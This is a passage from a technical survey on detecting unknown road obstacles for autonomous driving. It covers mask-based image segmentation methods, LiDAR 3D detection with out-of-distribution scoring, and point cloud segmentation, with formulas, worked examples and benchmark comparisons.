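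Grcić and colleagues ran a similar test in simulated towns, choosing the threshold in one town and using it in another. They also counted mistakes on unknown objects. DenseHybrid's mean IoU fell from 63% to 46%, although it scored best of the methods they compared.

How much segmentation accuracy a system loses by flagging anomalies depends heavily on where it operates. On ISSU's still images, the mean IoU of RbA trained on Indian roads fell from 73% to 68% when the threshold was set to find 95% of anomalous pixels. When RbA was trained on Cityscapes, its mean IoU fell from 58% to 12%, because finding the same share of anomalies meant flagging 81% of normal pixels. A threshold that flagged only 5% of normal pixels kept mean IoU at 55%, but 5% of a Cityscapes-sized image is still about 105,000 pixels, ten times the area of an armchair 100 pixels across.

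PixOOD has two versions, one with a separate threshold for each class and one with a shared model and a single threshold. The class-by-class version limits the rejection rate within each class, but it first has to assign each pixel to a class, and mistakes at boundaries cause false alarms. Its average AP over whole images from two datasets was 55%, compared with 77% for the shared version. Neither version checks whether neighbouring patches belong to the same object, so any threshold strict enough to avoid false alarms on the road can leave holes in large unknown objects.

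## From pixels to whole unknown objects

Mask-based segmentation networks predict whole regions and then classify each one, so they are less likely than PixOOD to leave holes in a large object. A region that the network does not assign to any known class is evidence of an unknown object.

### How a mask-based network divides an image

Most of the methods below build on Mask2Former, a segmentation network from 2022. It has a fixed set of queries, typically 100, each of which can describe one region of the image. Each query outputs a mask, with a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel, and a probability for each class, including "no object". During training, an algorithm finds the best one-to-one pairing between annotated regions and queries, and the unpaired queries learn to output "no object".

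The logit of class k at a pixel combines all N queries:

$$L_k=\sum_{n=1}^{N}P_n(k)\,M_n$$

P_n(k) is the probability that query n assigns to class k, and M_n is the query's mask value at the pixel. Suppose the armchair stands in the lane. The road query assigns 98% to "road", but its mask value on the armchair is only 0.08, so it adds about 0.08 to the road logit. A spare query has a mask value of 0.9 on the armchair, but it assigns 97% to "no object" and 1% to each known class, so it adds only about 0.01 to each known class's logit. The road logit is therefore about 0.09, and the logits of the other two known classes are lower.

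Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022) tested in *RbA* how much the queries depend on one another. For each class, they removed every query except the one specialising in it, since most queries specialise in one class. IoU hardly changed for most classes, but it dropped for rare ones such as trains, trucks and buses. The network therefore behaves much like a set of separate yes-or-no classifiers, and all their scores can be low at the same pixel.

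### Rejected by all

The rejected-by-all score, RbA, adds up the evidence for every known class and reverses the sign:

$$S_{\text{RbA}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tanh(L_k)$$

The tanh function keeps each term between 0 and 1. The table uses invented logits to show the score for four kinds of pixel that Nayal and colleagues distinguish. A higher score means the pixel is more likely to be unknown.

| Pixel | Vehicle | Person | Road | Maximum logit score | RbA |
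|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a car | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.95 | −0.77 |
| Border of car and road | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.45 | −0.50 | −0.88 |
| Cluttered background | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.73 |
| Armchair | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.16 |

The armchair ranks highest under both scores, but its margin over the background is 0.21 with maximum logit and 0.57 with RbA. Maximum logit uses only the strongest class, so a pixel whose evidence is split between classes gets a high anomaly score. RbA adds up the evidence for all known classes, which removes many false alarms at borders.

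On the same Mask2Former without outlier training, replacing maximum logit with RbA raised AP on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 web photographs, only from 77% to 78%, though it lowered FPR95 from 17% to 12%. The backbone mattered far more. RbA's AP was 78% with Swin-B, a transformer, but 38% with ResNet-101 and 22% with WideResNet-38. Part of the progress credited to masks may therefore come from better features.

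Nayal and colleagues also fine-tuned 0.21% of the network's parameters on pasted objects, which raised AP to 85%. Mean IoU on the known classes stayed at about 82%, whereas PEBAL, an earlier outlier-training method, reduced it to 75% on the same network.

### Mask2Anomaly

*Mask2Anomaly* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler score, f = 1 − max L_k, and changes the network instead. Mask2Former normally updates each query using only the pixels inside its current mask, so an unknown object in the background can get little attention. Mask2Anomaly adds a second attention step for the pixels outside the mask.

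It also trains on COCO objects pasted into street scenes. The loss pushes f towards 0 on normal pixels and above 0.75 on pasted ones:

$$\mathcal L=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 f^2 & \text{normal pixel}\\ \tfrac12\max(0,\ 0.75-f)^2 & \text{pasted pixel}\end{cases}$$

(The paper prints the negative known-class score in place of f, which would train the network to claim no normal pixel. The version here follows the paper's description of the loss.)

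Finally, a refinement step sets the score to zero wherever the network predicts "stuff" other than road, such as sky or vegetation. Mask2Anomaly reached an AP of 88.7% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's AnomalyTrack and 93.3% on its ObstacleTrack. The changes also improved the detection of whole objects. In a comparison by He and colleagues, component F1 rose from 15% with plain Mask2Former to 49% with Mask2Anomaly on AnomalyTrack, and from 5% to 70% on ObstacleTrack.

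### Maskomaly: using queries that Mask2Former discards

Mask2Former normally ignores queries that output "no object". Ackermann and Sakaridis (2023), in *Maskomaly*, found that some of them reliably outline unknown objects, even though the network trained only on known classes. Their method needs no further training and combines two scores:

$$S=0.6\,\min_{n\in\text{known}}\!\big(1-M_n\max_k P_n(k)\big)+0.4\,\max_{n\in A}\,M_n P_n(\text{no object})$$

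The first part is high where no query assigns the pixel to a known class. The second is high where a query from a selected set A covers the pixel and labels it "no object". For the armchair above, the two parts are 0.92 and 0.87, and S is 0.90. If the spare query were not in A, and no other query in A covered the armchair, S would be 0.55. Maskomaly also lowers the score where two known masks meet.

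The "training-free" method still uses labelled unknowns. Ackermann and Sakaridis chose set A by comparing each query's masks with the labelled unknown objects in the ten validation images of AnomalyTrack. They also used those images to find queries that cover ambiguous ground, and added them to the known queries. On the AnomalyTrack test images, the complete method reached an AP of 93.4%, compared with 58.4% for the known-class part with the border correction.

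Maskomaly's scores also make it easier to choose a threshold. On RoadAnomaly, its F1 score stayed above 60% over a continuous 67% of the threshold range. The figure for entropy maximisation was only 25%, although its AP was higher (79.7% against 70.9%).

The method works poorly when a known-class mask covers the unknown object. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, such masks covered more than half of the anomalous pixels.

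### Finding gaps in the road

Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, address this weakness by looking for holes in the road mask. An armchair in the lane should leave a hole there even if another query labels it "car". Their method adds four steps to Maskomaly:

1. Take the mask of the query that consistently covers the road, and keep pixels with a value above 0.5.
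2. Trace the outline of this region and fill it in. Any pixels inside the outline that the road mask does not cover are gaps.
3. Cut out the image patch around each gap and use CLIP to compare it with descriptions of the 19 known classes, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road".
4. If CLIP gives a known class more than 80%, treat the patch as known. Otherwise, set the gap's anomaly score to 0.99.

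If CLIP gives "car" 95% for one gap and no class more than 40% for another, the method accepts the car and flags the armchair. But the probabilities of the 19 descriptions sum to one, so CLIP can be overconfident about an armchair just as an ordinary classifier can. Yan and Elger therefore also tried adding general descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road", so that CLIP could assign probability to these instead of to a known class.

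On Lost and Found, AP rose from 17.2% for their rerun of Maskomaly to 67.4%, and to 75.0% with the general descriptions. FPR95 fell from 36% to 11%. On AnomalyTrack, AP was 92.8%, compared with 94.1% for Maskomaly. These figures come from the same ten validation images that Ackermann and Sakaridis used to choose their queries, so they may be too high for both methods, and the small difference between them is weak evidence that either is better. The Lost and Found gain is much better evidence because it is 50 points, measured on 100 images.

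The method depends on the road mask leaving a gap, so it misses a flat piece of debris if the road query covers it. It may also miss an object at the edge of the road, because the object could make a notch in the outline instead of an enclosed hole.

### SAFe: averaging the score over a segment

Delić and colleagues built SAFe on frozen features. It starts from a model of what known classes look like, then adds whole regions.

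1. **Extract features.** Two frozen networks, both versions of DINOv3, process the image. A transformer captures the overall meaning of the scene and a convolutional network keeps local detail. Together they supply three feature maps.
2. **Estimate densities.** For each map, a normalizing flow estimates how common a feature vector z is within each known class y. A normalizing flow is a reversible function that turns a complicated distribution into a simple one, here a Gaussian for each class.
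3. **Score each location.** SAFe weights the class densities by how often each class occurs in training, adds them up, rescales the results for the three maps and sums them. Low density means a high anomaly score.
4. **Average over segments.** SAM 3, a general segmentation model, divides the image into masks from a regular grid of points. SAFe gives each mask its mean anomaly score.
5. **Remove known background.** SAM 3 also finds "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky" from their names, and SAFe lowers the score there to the minimum in the image.

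The density in step 3 and the averaged score in step 4 are

$$p(z)=\sum_y p(z\mid y)\,P(y),\qquad S_{\text{seg}}=\frac{\sum_n s_n M_n}{\sum_n M_n}$$

where s_n is the mean score within mask n, and M_n is the mask's value at the pixel. Suppose 70% of the armchair's area scores 4 and the rest scores 0. With a threshold of 2, the separate scores would leave holes. If SAM 3 outlines the armchair correctly, the whole segment scores 2.8 and passes the threshold. The same averaging can spread a false alarm over an entire segment of normal background, which is why SAFe needs step 5.

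On Lost and Found, averaging raised SAFe's AP from 60% to 77%, and removing background raised it to 81%. But FPR95 worsened from 2.5% to 6.7% and then 11.0%, so the last few anomalous pixels became harder to find. The same two steps raised PixOOD's AP on this dataset from 41% to 73%. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a moving vehicle. SAM 3 accounts for three quarters of that time.

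### Boxes, text and layout

Three other methods add different information about objects or scenes.

**OoDDINO** (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a text-prompted detector to draw boxes around suspicious areas, then learns one threshold for pixels inside the boxes and another for pixels outside. The learned threshold allows pixels outside the boxes to still count as anomalous. Treating them all as normal reduced the AnomalyTrack AP of RPL, a pixel-level method, from 89% to 75%, because the detector missed objects. Adding OoDDINO to RbA raised component F1 from 61% to 90% on ObstacleTrack and from 47% to 55% on AnomalyTrack, but AP on AnomalyTrack fell.

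**VL-Anomaly**, from He and colleagues, trains Mask2Anomaly's features to match CLIP's text features for the known classes. This should stop the model from marking an oddly coloured tree as unknown, because the tree's features still match "vegetation". On AnomalyTrack, pixel-level AP rose by more than six points, but component F1, which measures how well the model finds separate regions, stayed at about 49%.

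**LARAD** (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) focuses on where objects are. It cuts background objects out of Cityscapes images and pastes them onto the road. A pasted bin, for example, has a familiar texture, so the network has to learn that its position is wrong. Adding about 6,000 such images to training raised AP on RoadAnomaly from 92.1% to 94.1%. LARAD also reached 96.6% on the AnomalyTrack test images, slightly above UNO's 96.3%. It runs at 14 frames per second on a desktop graphics card, but it still wrongly flagged a carriage and distant mountains.

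The next table shows what three methods changed when added to an existing one. Each cell gives AP before and after.

| Addition | AnomalyTrack | ObstacleTrack | Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road gaps, added to Maskomaly | 94.1% → 92.8% | 88.5% → 93.2% | 17.2% → 67.4% |
| OoDDINO, added to RbA | 90.9% → 85.6% | 91.8% → 94.5% | not tested |
| VL-Anomaly, built on Mask2Anomaly | 88.7% → 95.1% | 93.3% → 91.0% | 46.0% → 69.5% |

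The gain that He and colleagues report for VL-Anomaly on the Lost and Found validation images is doubtful. They give Mask2Anomaly an AP of 46.0% and an FPR95 of 4.4%, but Yan and Elger list it at 69.4% and 9.5% on the same images, close to VL-Anomaly's 69.5% and 8.4%. If Yan and Elger's figures are right, aligning the features with text barely improved the results on these images.

LARAD's 77.8% on Lost and Found also looks low next to the 93.6% that Mu and colleagues list for PixOOD. The PixOOD figure appears to be the one Vojíř and colleagues obtained by scoring only the road area, so the two may not be comparable.

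### Telling unknown objects apart

An anomaly mask that is correct at every pixel may not show how many objects are present. If two armchairs of equal size stand side by side, a system may mark all their pixels correctly but join them into one region, which has an IoU of 50% with either armchair. A vehicle that has to track two animals moving in different directions needs a separate mask for each.

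Rai and colleagues look for separate unknown objects in the area not assigned to any known class. They split this area into connected regions. A region counts as an unknown object if it overlaps one of the network's masks whose class probabilities suggest a "thing" more than "stuff". SAFe also starts from connected regions, but replaces them with masks from SAM 3, which can separate objects that touch.

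OoDIS adds labels for individual objects to SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Its instance AP averages over several IoU thresholds, so the score depends on how accurate the outlines are as well as on whether objects are separated correctly. UGainS, listed in the table, prompts an earlier version of SAM at points where the segmentation network is uncertain.

| Method | Lost and Found | AnomalyTrack | ObstacleTrack |
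|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 11.7% | 4.8% | 17.2% |
| UGainS | 27.1% | 11.4% | 27.2% |
| SAFe | 32.6% | 17.7% | 41.7% |

SAFe's pixel AP is about 96% on both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks, so finding anomalous pixels is now much easier than separating the objects. At an IoU threshold of 50%, its instance AP rises to 26% on AnomalyTrack and 67% on ObstacleTrack. Inaccurate outlines therefore explain part of the low scores, particularly for obstacles.

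PANIC tests the same ability with panoptic quality (PQ), which multiplies the mean IoU of matched objects by an F1 score for finding them. If a system matches three of four unknown objects with a mean IoU of 0.8 and reports one false object, its F1 is 0.75 and its PQ is 60%. SAFe has a PQ of 62.0%, compared with 52.9% for Prior2Former and 21.6% for Con2MAV, two other methods that separate unknown objects. Yet Con2MAV has a slightly higher pixel AP than SAFe (95.7% against 94.9%). PQ here also includes the known part of the image as a single region, which is probably easier to segment, so the PQ for unknown objects alone may be lower.

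In a harder PANIC task, the system must group unknown objects by kind, so that all armchairs get the same new label. SAFe's PQ drops to 50.3%, still twice Con2MAV's 25.1%. SAFe rarely mixes kinds within a group (92% homogeneity), but it often splits one kind across several groups (72% completeness).

ISSU uses open IoU to check whether a system can still label the known classes, counting confusion with unknown objects as an error. It does not score separate objects. On still images, with training on Indian roads and a threshold that flags 5% of normal pixels, open IoU was 46% for SAFe and 67% for RbA. ISSU's temporal subset is harder for both methods. AP for road obstacles was 87% for SAFe and 57% for RbA, but over the whole frame it was lower, at 54% and 38%.

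### Objects beside or above the road

Several of these methods assume that dangerous objects stand on the road. This removes many false alarms, but it can also make them miss a branch hanging over the lane or a mattress about to slide off a bridge.

Whether it does depends on how a method uses the road. Yan and Elger's method only raises scores inside gaps in the road. Other pixels keep their Maskomaly score, so the score of an overhead branch doesn't change. The suppression steps in Mask2Anomaly and SAFe are riskier. If the network labels the branch "vegetation" or "sky", or if SAM 3 includes it in a mask for one of those words, its anomaly score drops to the minimum, however high it was before. The same could happen to an animal on the verge if it is treated as "terrain".

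The usual benchmarks are unlikely to reveal this failure. Ackermann and Sakaridis note that every unknown object in RoadAnomaly stands on a street or the ground, and they say this is why their ground queries help so much there. Lost and Found and ObstacleTrack are designed to focus on the road. AnomalyTrack includes objects elsewhere in the scene, and it is the only track where searching for road gaps brought no improvement.

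ISSU offers a closer comparison. On still images, with training on Indian roads, SAFe and RbA both had an AP of 95.8% for obstacles on the road. Over the whole frame, however, SAFe's AP was about 20 points lower than that of RbA, which has no road rule. Suppression may have erased some objects off the road, but SAFe may also have raised more false alarms on buildings and other surroundings that it does not suppress. A test that reports recall for unknown objects by position, with suppression on and off, would separate the two explanations.

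## Unknown objects in 3D detection from laser scans

A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever surface its beams hit, so an armchair in the lane returns points whether or not the detector has learned to recognise armchairs. But the detector still has to turn those points into a box, and most methods for unknown objects in 3D only assess boxes it has already produced.

### From laser points to boxes

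Three of the methods below build on CenterPoint, a detector that Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl introduced in *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (2020). It works in four steps:

1. Divide the space around the car into cells and summarise the points in each one. The cells are either voxels, small blocks of about 10 × 10 × 20 cm, or pillars, which cover the full height of the scene.
2. Flatten the result into a bird's-eye-view feature map, a grid seen from above with a feature vector at each location.
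3. Compute a heatmap over this grid for each known class. A peak marks the probable centre of an object, and its height gives the confidence.
4. At each peak, use the features to predict the object's exact position, height above the ground, size, heading and speed.

In training, the target heatmap has a small bump at the centre of each annotated object and is close to zero elsewhere. If an armchair is not annotated, the detector therefore learns to ignore armchairs, as image detectors do.

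Laser scans contain much less detail than images. A scan in the nuScenes driving dataset has about 30,000 points, while a Cityscapes image has 2.1 million pixels. An object twice as far away appears half as wide and half as tall, so it returns about a quarter as many points. An armchair that returns 80 points at 10 metres returns about 20 at 20 metres and 5 at 40 metres. The points record position and reflection strength, but no colour or fine texture, and they cover only the side facing the scanner.

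Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, add that objects of the same class look very different from different viewpoints, which makes it harder to separate known objects from unknown ones. But they also see an advantage in 3D geometry, because sizes are in metres and do not shrink with distance. A "pedestrian" two metres wide is therefore suspicious anywhere in the scan.

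Sparse points also affect how researchers score detectors. nuScenes matches a predicted box to a real object by the distance between their centres rather than by their overlap. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that sparse laser data is often not enough to estimate an object's exact extent.

### Early work: golf carts, bike racks and ghosts

In *Open-set 3D Object Detection*, Cen, Yun and colleagues (2021) divided the task into finding regions that probably contain an unknown object and fitting boxes to them. In their example, a detector trained without golf carts mistakes a golf cart for known objects. They trained the features of each known class to gather around a prototype, then added up an object's distances to all the prototypes.

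Suppose three prototypes each lie 6 units from the other two. A car on the vehicle prototype has distances of 0, 6 and 6, which sum to 12. An object at the centre of the triangle they form is about 3.5 from each, which gives a sum of 10.4. A low sum indicates an unknown object because, according to the survey *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022), unknown objects land near the centre of the feature space. An unknown object far outside the triangle would have a high sum and be classified as known. In the second step, a clustering algorithm groups the laser points in the region and refines the box.

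The tests were narrow, using KITTI, an older driving dataset, with vans and trucks as the unknowns, and a private dataset with only 600 unknown objects (Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2024, *HD-OOD3D*).

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Huang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) defines an object as out-of-distribution if it belongs to none of the classes the detector is meant to find. The definition leaves out the background class because that class covers everything else, so strictly no object would fall outside the training classes. The study is limited to objects that the detector puts a box around, such as a bike rack that it reported as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.86.

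They pasted objects from several sources into KITTI scans, ran the PointPillars detector on the scans, and scored the resulting boxes. One score came from a normalizing flow fitted to the features of known objects. The table gives the AUROC for three of the scores.

| Score | Simulated objects | Objects KITTI ignores | Background mistaken for pedestrians | Unusual Waymo vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
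| Maximum softmax | 96.0% | 95.6% | 82.8% | 83.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 88.3% | 86.3% | 72.5% | 88.3% |
| Normalizing flow | 93.6% | 85.8% | 91.7% | 85.4% |

No score was best for every kind of object. Using pasted objects also weakens the test, because they lack the empty "shadow" that a real object leaves behind it by blocking the laser. Huang and colleagues argue that the detector had already been trained with pasted objects. That makes odd detections less likely, but a score could still depend on the missing shadow.

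*LS-VOS* addresses a different error, "ghost" detections, where the detector reports a pedestrian in a roadside bush, for example. It adapts the artificial outliers of VOS to laser scans. An auto-encoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, reduces the features of a known object to a shorter vector z. The method adds noise before reconstructing them:

$$z^{*}=z+\beta(\alpha+u),\qquad u\sim\text{Uniform}(0,1)$$

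With the usual settings of α = 0.25 and β = 1, each number in z increases by between 0.25 and 1.25. Larger increases produce outliers that are easier to tell from known objects. On KITTI, the method lowered FPR95 to 26.5%, from 32.3% with the detector's own confidence. VOS reached 28.4% and plain random noise 29.0%.

We can learn little about unknown objects from these results, because the test counts any box with too little overlap with an annotated object as an outlier. A badly placed box on a real car therefore counts the same as a box on an armchair. A system should also handle outliers differently, deleting a ghost detection but keeping the box on the armchair and changing its label.

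### Stretching known objects

Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, made artificial unknowns by rescaling the laser points of known objects. They randomly selected half of the objects with at least five points and scaled each one's length, width and height independently. Each scaling factor had an 80% chance of lying between 0.1 and 0.5 and a 20% chance of lying between 1.5 and 3.

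Suppose a car is 4.5 m long, 1.9 m wide and 1.6 m high. Scaling these dimensions by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 gives an object 0.9 m long, 0.95 m wide and 0.8 m high, about the size of an armchair. It still has all the car's points, squeezed into a smaller space, so it does not look like a real scan of an armchair.

A small network then learns to separate normal objects from rescaled ones, while the detector stays unchanged. For each object, the network receives the features at the centre, the box dimensions, the logits and the predicted class, so it can detect inconsistencies between them. During training, it uses the features at the true positions of the rescaled objects, because the detector misses most of them.

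The method assumes that real unknown objects affect the detector's features much as known objects with the wrong proportions do. This is reasonable for a pushcart but less so for a fallen branch. Rescaling can also turn a car into something like a truck, which trains the network to reject real trucks.

### Labelling confident false detections

Soum-Fontez and colleagues looked for real unknown objects in the training scans instead. From each scan, their method takes the five most confident boxes that overlap no annotated known object and labels them "unknown". ORE does much the same with image proposals.

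They compared several sources of training examples on Argoverse 2, a driving dataset with denser scans than nuScenes. They treated 15 common classes as known and 11 rare ones, including strollers, wheelchairs and dogs, as unknown. Here and in the rest of the 3D results, AP treats unknown objects as the positive class.

| Training examples of "unknown" | AUROC | FPR95 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known features with Gaussian noise | 66.5% | 84.5% | 3.7% |
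| Furniture and other 3D models pasted into scans | 70.6% | 78.7% | 5.0% |
| Blends of two known objects | 72.1% | 72.4% | 7.4% |
| Rescaled known objects | 77.2% | 75.3% | 6.3% |
| Five most confident false detections | 81.9% | 68.2% | 8.8% |
| True labels of the unknown objects | 86.8% | 51.1% | 20.0% |

The false detections worked best among the methods that do not use true labels. Kösel and colleagues later pointed out that using them assumes the training scans contain unknown objects and the detector can find them. Many of the labels are probably also wrong. The validation scans contain an average of only 1.2 objects from the unknown classes, so most of the five boxes per scan would have to cover something else, such as another unlabelled object or background. The choice of five also came from tests on labelled unknowns.

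### ALOOD: comparing laser features with words

*ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) uses no real or artificial unknown objects in training. It trains the features of known objects to match text descriptions of those objects in CLIP's feature space. It requires only the text encoder from CLIP, which turns a sentence into a vector.

For each box from an unchanged CenterPoint detector, ALOOD builds a vector v in these steps:

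1. **Adapt the feature map.** A small convolutional network adjusts the detector's bird's-eye-view features.
2. **Describe the object.** The feature vector at the centre of the box gets a weight of 90%, and a summary of the whole scene gets 10%.
3. **Add the box.** A linear layer turns the box's position, size and heading into 64 more numbers.
4. **Project into CLIP's space.** Another linear layer turns the combined features into v, which has the same length as CLIP's text vectors.

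The training text comes in two forms, chosen at random. One gives only the class, as in "This object is a pedestrian." The other adds the object's coordinates, dimensions and heading, so that two pedestrians can have different descriptions. The loss for object i is

$$\ell_i=-\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j\in P_i}\ln\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,t_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{r}e^{\cos(v_i,t_r)/\tau}}$$

Here t_j is the text vector for object j, P_i is the set of objects in the training batch with the same class as object i, and τ is a learned constant. The loss falls as v_i points more towards the descriptions of its own class and away from those of other classes.

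After training, the text encoder is no longer necessary, because one stored vector t_k for each known class is enough. With the sign set so that a higher score means "more likely unknown", the score is

$$S_{\text{ALOOD}}=-\lVert v\rVert\,\max_k\cos(v,t_k)$$

Suppose a car's vector v has length 10 and a cosine of 0.8 with "car", while the armchair's v has length 4 and a cosine of 0.7 with "barrier". The cosines are close, but multiplying them by the lengths gives scores of 8 for the car and 2.8 for the armchair. In the published tests, the scores of known and unknown objects overlapped heavily when they left out length.

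Multiplying the length by the cosine gives the dot product of v with a text vector scaled to length one, so ALOOD's score is the maximum logit of a linear classifier whose class weights come from CLIP instead of training. The score relies on unknown objects producing vectors that are short or point away from every known class name. Training on known objects encourages this but does not guarantee it.

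Much of the benefit comes from the box features. Removing them raised FPR95 from 37.3% to 46.4% and lowered AP from 21.5% to 13.1%, leaving both about the same as with maximum softmax. Removing position and size from the text lowered AP less, to 18.4%. No published comparison replaces CLIP's text vectors with arbitrary ones, so it is unclear how much the language itself contributes.

### The nuScenes OOD benchmark

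The main test for these methods comes from the 2024 rescaling paper. CenterPoint trains on the ten standard nuScenes classes, and nine classes that the standard benchmark ignores count as unknown. Kösel and colleagues removed training scenes containing these nine classes so that the detector would not learn to treat them as background. This cut the training data by about 35% but lowered mAP only from 55.6% to 54.1%.

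The unknown objects are real and appear in ordinary traffic alongside known ones, which avoids the problem of missing shadows. They are not very varied, though. Of the 4,513 in the validation set, 3,332 are things that people push or pull, such as carts, and 620 are debris. There are only 37 animals and no wheelchairs. The 103 police vehicles and ambulances are an odd choice for a laser benchmark, because their shapes can be close to those of ordinary cars and vans. Known objects outnumber unknown ones by more than 40 to 1. (The published counts for the known classes add up to 187,528, although the printed total is 204,528.)

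The test includes a predicted box only if its centre is within half a metre of an annotated object's centre. FPR95 treats known boxes as the positive class, as in image detection. The 2026 paper reports results for both versions of CenterPoint.

| Score | Voxels: FPR95 | Voxels: AUROC | Voxels: AP | Pillars: FPR95 | Pillars: AUROC | Pillars: AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 44.6% | 88.9% | 13.7% | 46.0% | 90.4% | 19.3% |
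| Maximum logit | 55.9% | 85.9% | 10.0% | 66.9% | 85.6% | 11.2% |
| Energy | 73.8% | 82.2% | 5.3% | 89.2% | 78.8% | 5.7% |
| Rescaling | 37.0% | 89.0% | 24.7% | 66.7% | 84.2% | 10.2% |
| ALOOD | 37.3% | 90.2% | 21.5% | 38.8% | 91.2% | 24.7% |

With voxels, rescaling and ALOOD have almost the same FPR95, and rescaling has the higher AP. With pillars, rescaling does much worse than maximum softmax, which needs no training, while ALOOD's results hardly change. The scaling factors came from experiments with the voxel version, so they may not suit the pillar version. ALOOD's stability is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to one dataset and two versions from the same family of detectors.

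Maximum softmax also beats maximum logit and energy by a wide margin here. A plausible reason is that a distant car with few points produces low logits for every class. Softmax cancels this shared drop, but the other two scores do not, which makes the car more likely to be flagged as unknown.

Because unknown objects are rare, an AUROC of about 90% corresponds to an AP of only 21% to 25%. Even the network that Soum-Fontez and colleagues trained with true labels of unknown objects reached an AP of only 20% on Argoverse 2. They had left out scans without unknown objects, and including those scans lowered AP to 12.6%.

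### Unknown objects without a box

The benchmark ignores every unknown object that gets no matching box. Soum-Fontez and colleagues measured how many objects do get one, using a confidence threshold of 0.3 and a looser matching distance of 2 metres. On nuScenes, CenterPoint produced a matching box for 12.9% of unknown objects and 45.0% of known ones. On Argoverse 2, the shares were 24.1% and 50.2%.

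Combining the nuScenes figures with ALOOD's voxel results gives only a rough estimate of how the whole system would perform, because the two studies used different matching rules. Of 100 unknown objects, about 13 would get a box, and ALOOD would mark 8 of these "unknown" and accept 5 as known. The other 87 would not appear in the output. Across the validation set, the same threshold would mark as "unknown" about 4,200 boxes around known objects and about 365 around unknown ones, so only one "unknown" label in twelve or thirteen would be correct.

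Some of the missing objects may be too far away for any detector to find. The standard nuScenes rules exclude known objects beyond 30 to 50 metres, depending on the class, and objects that returned no laser or radar signal. But the known objects also include distant ones, and CenterPoint boxed known objects more than three times as often as unknown ones.

Discarding difficult objects can also make a method look better. Soum-Fontez and colleagues scored the same kind of network on Argoverse 2 under different evaluation settings.

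| Confidence threshold | Matching distance | Unknown objects included | AUROC | FPR95 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 m | 7.6% | 93.6% | 32.6% | 24.8% |
| 0.5 | 2 m | 11.7% | 91.4% | 38.7% | 22.1% |
| 0.3 | 2 m | 26.2% | 88.6% | 51.1% | 20.0% |

(The paper gives the AUROC for the last setting as 86.8% elsewhere.) Every measure improves as the test covers fewer unknown objects. Results from papers that use different settings are therefore not comparable, and no result means much without the share of unknown objects that the detector drew boxes around.

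The benchmark also counts detections of real unknown objects as errors if nobody annotated the objects. In an example from Kösel and colleagues, CenterPoint labels a signboard "pedestrian", while their rescaling method correctly marks it as unknown. The benchmark does not count this as a success because signboards belong to neither list of classes.

### Adding cameras

Cameras supply the colour and texture that laser scans lack. *Towards Camera Open-set 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2024) addresses open-set detection for camera-based detectors, and two more recent methods combine images with laser points.

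In *Detecting What Matters*, Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) train a fused detector to label each object "harmful" or "harmless", rather than known or unknown, according to whether it overlaps a danger zone ahead of the car. The zone's length in metres is a minimum safe distance plus twice the car's speed in metres per second, and the zone turns with the steering.

An armchair would then be classed as harmful in the lane but harmless on the pavement, without needing an "unknown" label. But the rule depends only on position, so an empty plastic bag in the lane is also classed as harmful, and a ball rolling towards the road is classed as harmless until it enters the zone. The detector still has to find the object first. Taha and colleagues trained and tested the detector in a simulator because existing datasets did not suit the task.

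OP3Det, from *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is designed to find more objects. It uses SAM to outline everything in the training images. SAM often outlines parts of objects, such as a single cushion, so OP3Det thins out the points that prompt SAM where they lie close together in 3D, and uses an image detector trained without classes to remove fragments. The laser or depth points inside each remaining image box then form a cluster, which gives a 3D box for training.

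The detector learns from these boxes as well as the annotated ones. For each scene, it also learns how much weight to give to image features, point features and a combination of the two. Liu and colleagues report average recall up to 16 points higher than that of earlier open-world 3D detectors. The extra boxes directly address the missing ones, but OP3Det labels everything only as an object, so a separate step would still have to decide which objects are unknown. Creating the extra boxes also requires enough points to cluster, and a distant armchair with five points may not have enough.

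## Unknown objects in segmented point clouds

Point cloud segmentation gives every laser point a class label, so it can classify an object without first drawing a box around it. An armchair that returns only five points still gets five labels and five OOD scores. But *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a scan in which a standard network wrongly labels an armchair in the lane as "road", which would mark the space it occupies as free to drive on.

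A complete system has to decide which points belong to unknown objects and then group those points into separate objects.

### Clustering the points that no class claims

Wong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving*, built an early network for both steps, called OSIS. It gives each point an embedding, a list of numbers that training makes similar for points on the same object, whatever its class. OSIS also detects known objects and computes a prototype for each one, plus a prototype for each "stuff" class such as road. The score for matching a point with embedding φ to prototype k is

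$$-\frac{\lVert\phi-\mu_k\rVert^2}{2\sigma_k^2}-\frac{F}{2}\ln\sigma_k^2$$

where μ_k is the centre of the prototype, σ_k² its spread and F the length of the embedding. The point joins the prototype with the highest score, unless every score is below a learned constant U, in which case OSIS labels it "unknown".

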